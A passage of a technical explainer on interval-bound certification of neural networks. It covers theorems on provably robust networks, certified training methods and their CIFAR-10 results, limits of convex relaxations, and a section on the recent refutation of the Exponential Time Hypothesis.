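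The theorem also concerns the time needed to build the network and does not directly limit its size, so a small network might exist but be hard to find. The paper gives no lower bound on size, but its encoding yields one under a stronger assumption. Take a single formula that contains every possible three-literal clause over m variables, of which there are fewer than 8m³, and give each clause an extra variable that can switch it off. Setting the switches produces any 3-SAT formula over the m variables. In the encoding network, each setting corresponds to a box on which the switch inputs are constant and the other inputs range from 0 to 1. A single network with tight bounds on all these boxes would decide the satisfiability of every such formula, using one pass of interval analysis for each. If such a ReLU network had polynomial size, including the digits of its weights, satisfiability would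 have polynomial-size circuits. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

In the published abstract, Wang and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that producing a provably robust network is hard even for someone who already has a robust one. This is too strong if the network only has to be provably robust at a given list of points, such as a set of training images, because in that case the paper's indicator networks give an efficient construction.

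Suppose that n points fall into two classes, A and B, and that a gap separates the perturbation box of every point in A from that of every point in B. If a continuous robust classifier exists, so does this gap, because boxes that it classifies differently cannot touch. We can then build one indicator network for the perturbation box of each point in A, with a margin no wider than the gap and an error θ below 1/(2n), and add up the networks' outputs.

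- On the perturbation box of a point in A, that point's own indicator has a lower bound above 1 − θ. The others have lower bounds of at least 0, so the interval bound on the sum lies above 0.5.
- On the perturbation box of a point in B, every indicator has an upper bound below θ. There are at most n of them, so the interval bound on the sum lies below 0.5.

The sum is therefore provably robust at all n points and classifies them correctly. Each indicator uses 2m + 1 activations, so the network uses at most n(2m + 1). For 60,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels, that is about 94 million activations, or twice as many with ReLU. This is a large number, but far smaller than the 10¹³⁶⁴ boxes in the ten-cell grid.

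Such a network only memorises. It assigns every input far from the stored points of class A to class B, so it is useless on new data. The hardness theorem supports the sentence in the abstract if the new network must also follow the original one closely across the whole domain. The theorem does not establish how hard it is to find a network that is provably robust on given data and accurate on new data.

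### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness is evidence that a problem needs more than polynomial time, but it does not show how much more. To estimate that, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that, for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cm) on formulas with m variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it with algorithms that AI models had found. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a deterministic algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments. An internal Claude model found the algorithm's core without human input, and the result has a formal proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

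The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis does not affect the hardness of range approximation. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 raised to a constant times m log log m / √(log m), up to a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than m, which contradicts the hypothesis, but the running time is still far from polynomial. Whether P equals NP remains open, and so does whether coNP is a subset of NP.

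Lower bounds on running time that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported. The encoding of Wang and colleagues has one input per variable, so the hypothesis would have implied that range approximation takes time exponential in the number of inputs. That argument no longer works. Froese and colleagues used the hypothesis for a related problem, concluding that no algorithm can decide in time 2^o(h+d) whether a ReLU layer with h neurons and d inputs ever maps two different input vectors to the same output. Their proof that the problem is coNP-complete still stands, but the time bound no longer has a proof. Claims that brute force is nearly optimal may also be unsupported, because they usually assume the hypothesis or a variant of it.

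The bounds may still be true. Fortnow notes that the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false, and that the new algorithm brings no improvement for some other well-known NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. Translating those problems into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. The same is probably true of network verification, since a formula describing a network's arithmetic needs variables for the digits of its intermediate results.

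The algorithm also doesn't help with formulas of any realistic size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that even the algorithm's fastest version is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind today's practical satisfiability solvers.

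## What the theorem does and does not imply for certified training

The interval theorem also applies to classifiers that do more than memorise their training images. Wang and colleagues use it to show that every continuous classifier that is robust with some margin on a set of inputs has a provably robust neural network counterpart.

### From a robust classifier to a provably robust network

Let f be a continuous classifier with threshold 0.5, and let M be a set of inputs, such as the images in a test set. Suppose f is robust to perturbations up to ε at every input in M and never equals 0.5 on the boxes around these inputs. Then, for every squashable activation, some network N assigns each input in M to the same class as f and is provably robust at all of them.

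The proof is short:

1. Let δ′ be the smallest distance between f and 0.5 on any of the boxes. This is the margin.
2. Choose δ below δ′, and take a network N that is an interval approximation of f within δ.
3. If f is below 0.5 at x, its maximum on the box around x is at most 0.5 − δ′. The upper end of N's interval bound is within δ of that maximum, so it is also below 0.5.
4. The same argument, applied to the minimum, covers the other class.

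For example, if f is at most 0.3 on one box and at least 0.6 on another, the margin is 0.1. With δ = 0.05, the interval bound stays at or below 0.35 on the first box and at or above 0.55 on the second.

The margin is always positive if M is finite, because a continuous function attains its minimum distance from 0.5 on finitely many closed boxes. If M is infinite, the margin can be zero. For example, if f(x) = x and M contains every input below 0.5 − ε, then f is below 0.5 on every box but comes arbitrarily close to it, so no single δ works for all of them.

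The corollary also assumes that a robust classifier f exists. For a finite set of labelled images, one exists whenever the boxes of different classes do not touch. Whether such an f can also be accurate on unseen images is an empirical question. People recognise images just as well after perturbations of the usual sizes, which is some reason to think it can.

Baader and colleagues argue from the ReLU version of the theorem that a satisfactory trained network is itself a continuous function, so there is a second network that is equally accurate and that interval analysis can certify wherever a complete (exact) verifier could certify the first. They conclude that if training fails to find this second network, either the network being trained lacked capacity or the optimiser was unsuccessful.

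This is right for the training images. There is a third possibility for new images, because training may succeed on the training images and still produce a network that generalises badly.

### Training on worst-case outputs

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + Σ exp(sᵢ − s_y)), where s_y is the score of the correct class and the sum runs over the other classes. Robust training should instead reduce the largest loss in the box around each training image. Computing that maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so researchers approximate it from below or above.

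Adversarial training approximates the worst-case loss over a box of inputs from below, using the loss at a high-loss point found by an attack. Certified training usually approximates it from above, using interval analysis to bound every score on the box. The loss then combines the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for the others.

Suppose there are two classes, with scores of 3.5 for the correct one and 2 for the other. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.20. If the interval bounds on the box are [2, 5] and [1, 3], the worst-case difference is 3 − 2 = 1 and the worst-case loss is log(1 + e), or about 1.31. Training can reduce this loss by separating the scores or narrowing the intervals. Once the lower bound for the correct class exceeds every other upper bound, the network is provably robust at that image.

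Sven Gowal and colleagues introduced this form of training in 2018. They kept it stable by increasing ε gradually over hundreds of passes through the data, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss. Recent methods mix the interval loss with an adversarial loss. The mixture is no longer an upper bound on the true worst case, but the certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

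### The accuracy that certified training achieves

The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A perturbation of 8/255 can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. When Baader and colleagues proved their theorem, the best result they could cite for perturbations of this size came from Gowal and colleagues, who reached 32.04% certified accuracy and 49.49% standard accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images). Networks trained without regard to robustness had a standard accuracy above 95%.

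Two methods from 2026 begin with a "teacher", an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the one to be certified. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's internal features, a method called CC-Dist. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train it to match the teacher's class probabilities even on attacked images, and add the interval loss, a method they call AD-Cert. Their networks are seven-layer convolutional ReLU networks (CNN7s), and their verifier is α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that splits a problem into smaller cases until it can bound each one well enough.

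| Training method | Standard / certified accuracy at 2/255 | Standard / certified accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval loss, Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | – | 49.49% / 32.04% |
| Interval loss, later re-implementation | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% |
| CC-Dist, by De Palma | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| AD-Cert, by Melis and colleagues | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% |

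AD-Cert has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks at both sizes, but its lead at 8/255 is small. In a second comparison by Melis and colleagues, the same method reaches 35.60%. SortNet does better at 8/255 with a special architecture whose outputs never change by more than its inputs do.

At a perturbation radius of 8/255, certified accuracy for ReLU networks has risen by only 3.8 percentage points since 2018. Re-implementing the plain interval loss accounts for 3.2 of those points, so most of the gain came from better tuning, architecture and verification. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that progress at this radius has stalled and that older methods remain competitive when well tuned. They found more room for improvement at 2/255, where tuning alone raised both the standard and certified accuracy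 of one existing method by over a percentage point.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that the published figures are too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings using results on the test images. When the team chose settings on separate images instead, the results were always worse.

Imprecise verification explains little of the missing certified accuracy at 8/255. AD-Cert's network classifies 36.69% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and 35.84% are certified. Its true robust accuracy lies between these numbers, so a perfect verifier would raise certified accuracy by less than one point. The teacher, which has the same architecture, has 73.55% standard accuracy and 41.99% under attack, but α,β-CROWN certified none of the first ten images for it with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Making the network certifiable therefore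 lowered standard accuracy by about 20 points and accuracy under attack by about 5.

Even when a prediction is certified, the guarantee covers only small, coordinate-wise changes to the pixels. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that such certificates are unlikely to cover rotations or translations. They add that a certificate does not show that the prediction is correct, or that nobody had altered the image before the classifier received it.

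### Why looser bounds often train better

Training with interval bounds has consistently given better results than training with tighter relaxations alone, even though interval analysis is the loosest convex relaxation in common use. For a ReLU whose input x lies in [−1, 1], interval analysis shows only that the output y lies in [0, 1]. The triangle relaxation, the tightest convex relaxation that treats each neuron separately, adds the constraints that y is at least x and at most (x + 1)/2.

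Nikola Jovanović and colleagues examined this puzzle in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022). According to the summary in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023), they found that effective training depends on the loss's continuity and sensitivity as well as its tightness. Continuity means that a small change in the weights causes a small change in the loss, and sensitivity is how strongly the loss reacts to such changes. Of the relaxations they studied, only interval analysis did well on both.

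Unlike interval bounds, a tighter relaxation might switch between linear bounds and so lose continuity. CROWN, a widely used method, bounds each ReLU from below by a single line, typically y = 0 or y = x, and chooses between them according to the ReLU's input interval. A tiny change in the weights can alter which line it chooses and make the output bound jump.

Looseness also matters less once training has adapted the network to it. Yuhao Mao and colleagues later found that interval training produces networks on which interval bounds are comparatively tight. However, it also regularises the network strongly, which pushes it towards simpler functions and lowers its accuracy. The best current methods therefore reduce the weight of the interval loss. When Melis and colleagues did so on TinyImageNet, a larger image dataset, standard accuracy rose steadily. Certified accuracy also rose at first,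 then fell sharply once the weight became too small.

The difficulty of training with tight relaxations may have a solution. Stefan Balauca and colleagues reported in 2025 that smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise makes such training possible.

### Theorems about exact bounds

Several later theorems seem to contradict the interval theorem. *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022) proves that interval analysis cannot be exact everywhere for non-invertible functions, and that it cannot prove robustness on some simple datasets. An earlier version, *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), gives a dataset of three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in one class and 0 in the other.

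Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so their boxes do not touch at any radius below 1. Suppose a ReLU network's output is positive for the class of 0 and negative for the other class. If the network is robust at every radius below 1, its output must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it must be 0 at −1 and at 1. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network has the same output at two points, some interval strictly between them has an interval bound that contains that output. Some box around 0 with a radius below 1 therefore has a bound that contains 0, and interval analysis cannot prove robustness on that box, although the network is robust there.

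A fixed radius removes the problem. Let A(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(5(x − 0.9))) and consider the network

N(x) = 2A(x) + 2A(−x) − 3.

At radius 0.9, the network's interval bound is exactly [1, 1] around 0 and exactly [−1, −1] around the other two points, so four ReLUs are enough to prove robustness at all three. At radius 0.95, the exact range around 0 is [0.5, 1], but the interval bound is [0, 1], so the proof fails. Replacing 0.9 with 0.95 and the factor 5 with 10 in the network makes the proof succeed at radius 0.95. The same construction works for any radius r below 1 with the factor 1/(2 − 2r), which grows without limit as r approaches 1.

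The corollary of Wang and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. Each radius below 1 leaves a margin, so a suitable network exists for that radius, but a single network for all these radii would have to work with no margin. The 2021 version presents the impossibility result as an explanation for the poor results of certified training. That claim is too strong, because researchers train and test at a fixed radius.

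A second theorem in that version does apply at a fixed radius. It covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. If the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point, interval analysis cannot prove robustness at radius α for 2/α + 5 or more points (rounding 2/α up). At radius 0.5, this rules out a proof for nine or more points. The interval theorem does not guarantee a network with a single hidden layer, and even the small network above has two.

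Tighter relaxations have limits too. The 2023 paper by Baader and colleagues concerns max(x, y), which a network can compute as y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, the triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU from above by (x − y + 1)/2, so its bound on the sum is (x + y + 1)/2. This reaches 3/2 at the corner (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that for any finite ReLU network that computes max exactly, every relaxation that treats neurons separately is inexact on some box. This is because any such network behaves like the simple one close enough to a suitable point on the line x = y.

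The interval theorem guarantees that if a small error is allowed, some ReLU network approximates max(x, y) with interval bounds close to the true range. One such network divides [0, 1] into n levels and uses functions Sₖ(x) that rise from 0 to 1 as x crosses level k. Its output, the average of min(1, Sₖ(x) + Sₖ(y)) over all levels, differs from max(x, y) by at most 1/(2n). Every operation is increasing in x and y, so interval analysis finds the network's exact range on every box in the unit square. With 50 levels and 250 ReLUs, both ends of that range are within 0.01 of the correct values for max.

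Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, extend the barrier to relaxations that treat many neurons jointly. These relaxations can bound y + ReLU(x − y) exactly. On the unit square, for instance, they can include the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, so the sum is at most 1. But they cannot bound some other networks exactly, even if they use the smallest convex set that contains all the possible values of a whole layer.

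In one of the paper's examples, the first layer's possible outputs form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two segments that extend its sides along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 at all of these points. The smallest convex set containing them also includes (1, 1), where the value is 0, so the relaxation returns a lower bound of at most 0. Larger weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Relaxations that span any fixed fraction of the layers below 1 fail in the same way, as do relaxations of networks with sigmoid or tanh activations.

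Mao and colleagues give two ways around the barrier. One is to add neurons that clip the network's output to its exact range on the input region. This makes the bounds exact without changing the outputs there, but it is only of theoretical interest because it requires knowing the exact range in advance. Clipping also works for interval analysis on any one box. If the exact range is [l, u], replacing the output N with u − ReLU(u − l − ReLU(N − l)) confines the interval bound to [l, u]. The impossibility results for max and for the three points concern networks that must work on many boxes at once.

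The other way is to split the input region into parts on which the possible values of every layer form a convex set, compute exact bounds on each part and combine the results. Complete verifiers already split problems in a similar way, using relaxations that treat neurons separately. Relaxations that treat neurons jointly never need more parts in the worst case, and sometimes need exponentially fewer. Mao and colleagues suggest that training with joint relaxations may also work better, but leave this to future work.

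Their barrier is consistent with the interval theorem because the barrier concerns the worst network for a given relaxation, whereas in the interval theorem we can choose the network.

### Which explanations of the gap remain

If an accurate and robust classifier exists, the theorem guarantees that a network of some size can match it and have tight enough interval bounds. The absence of such a network therefore cannot explain the low certified accuracy, but several other explanations remain.

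Nobody knows how large a provably robust image classifier must be, so the networks may be too small. The teacher shows that a CNN7 can be considerably more accurate, but it doesn't show that a CNN7 can be this much more accurate and still be certifiable.

The optimiser may fail to find good networks even when they exist. Results at a perturbation radius of 2/255 provide direct evidence of this. Certified accuracy for ReLU networks rose from 55.99% with the plain interval loss to 65.08% with AD-Cert, and the main change was in the training loss. The paradox of certified training also suggests that optimisation is a problem.

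The data may be insufficient, or the networks may generalise badly. Training only makes a network robust around the training images, and the theorem doesn't imply that it will be robust around new ones. Comparing certified accuracy on training and test images would help to separate the explanations. A network that is provably robust on most training images but few test images generalises badly, while one that does poorly on both is too small or badly optimised.
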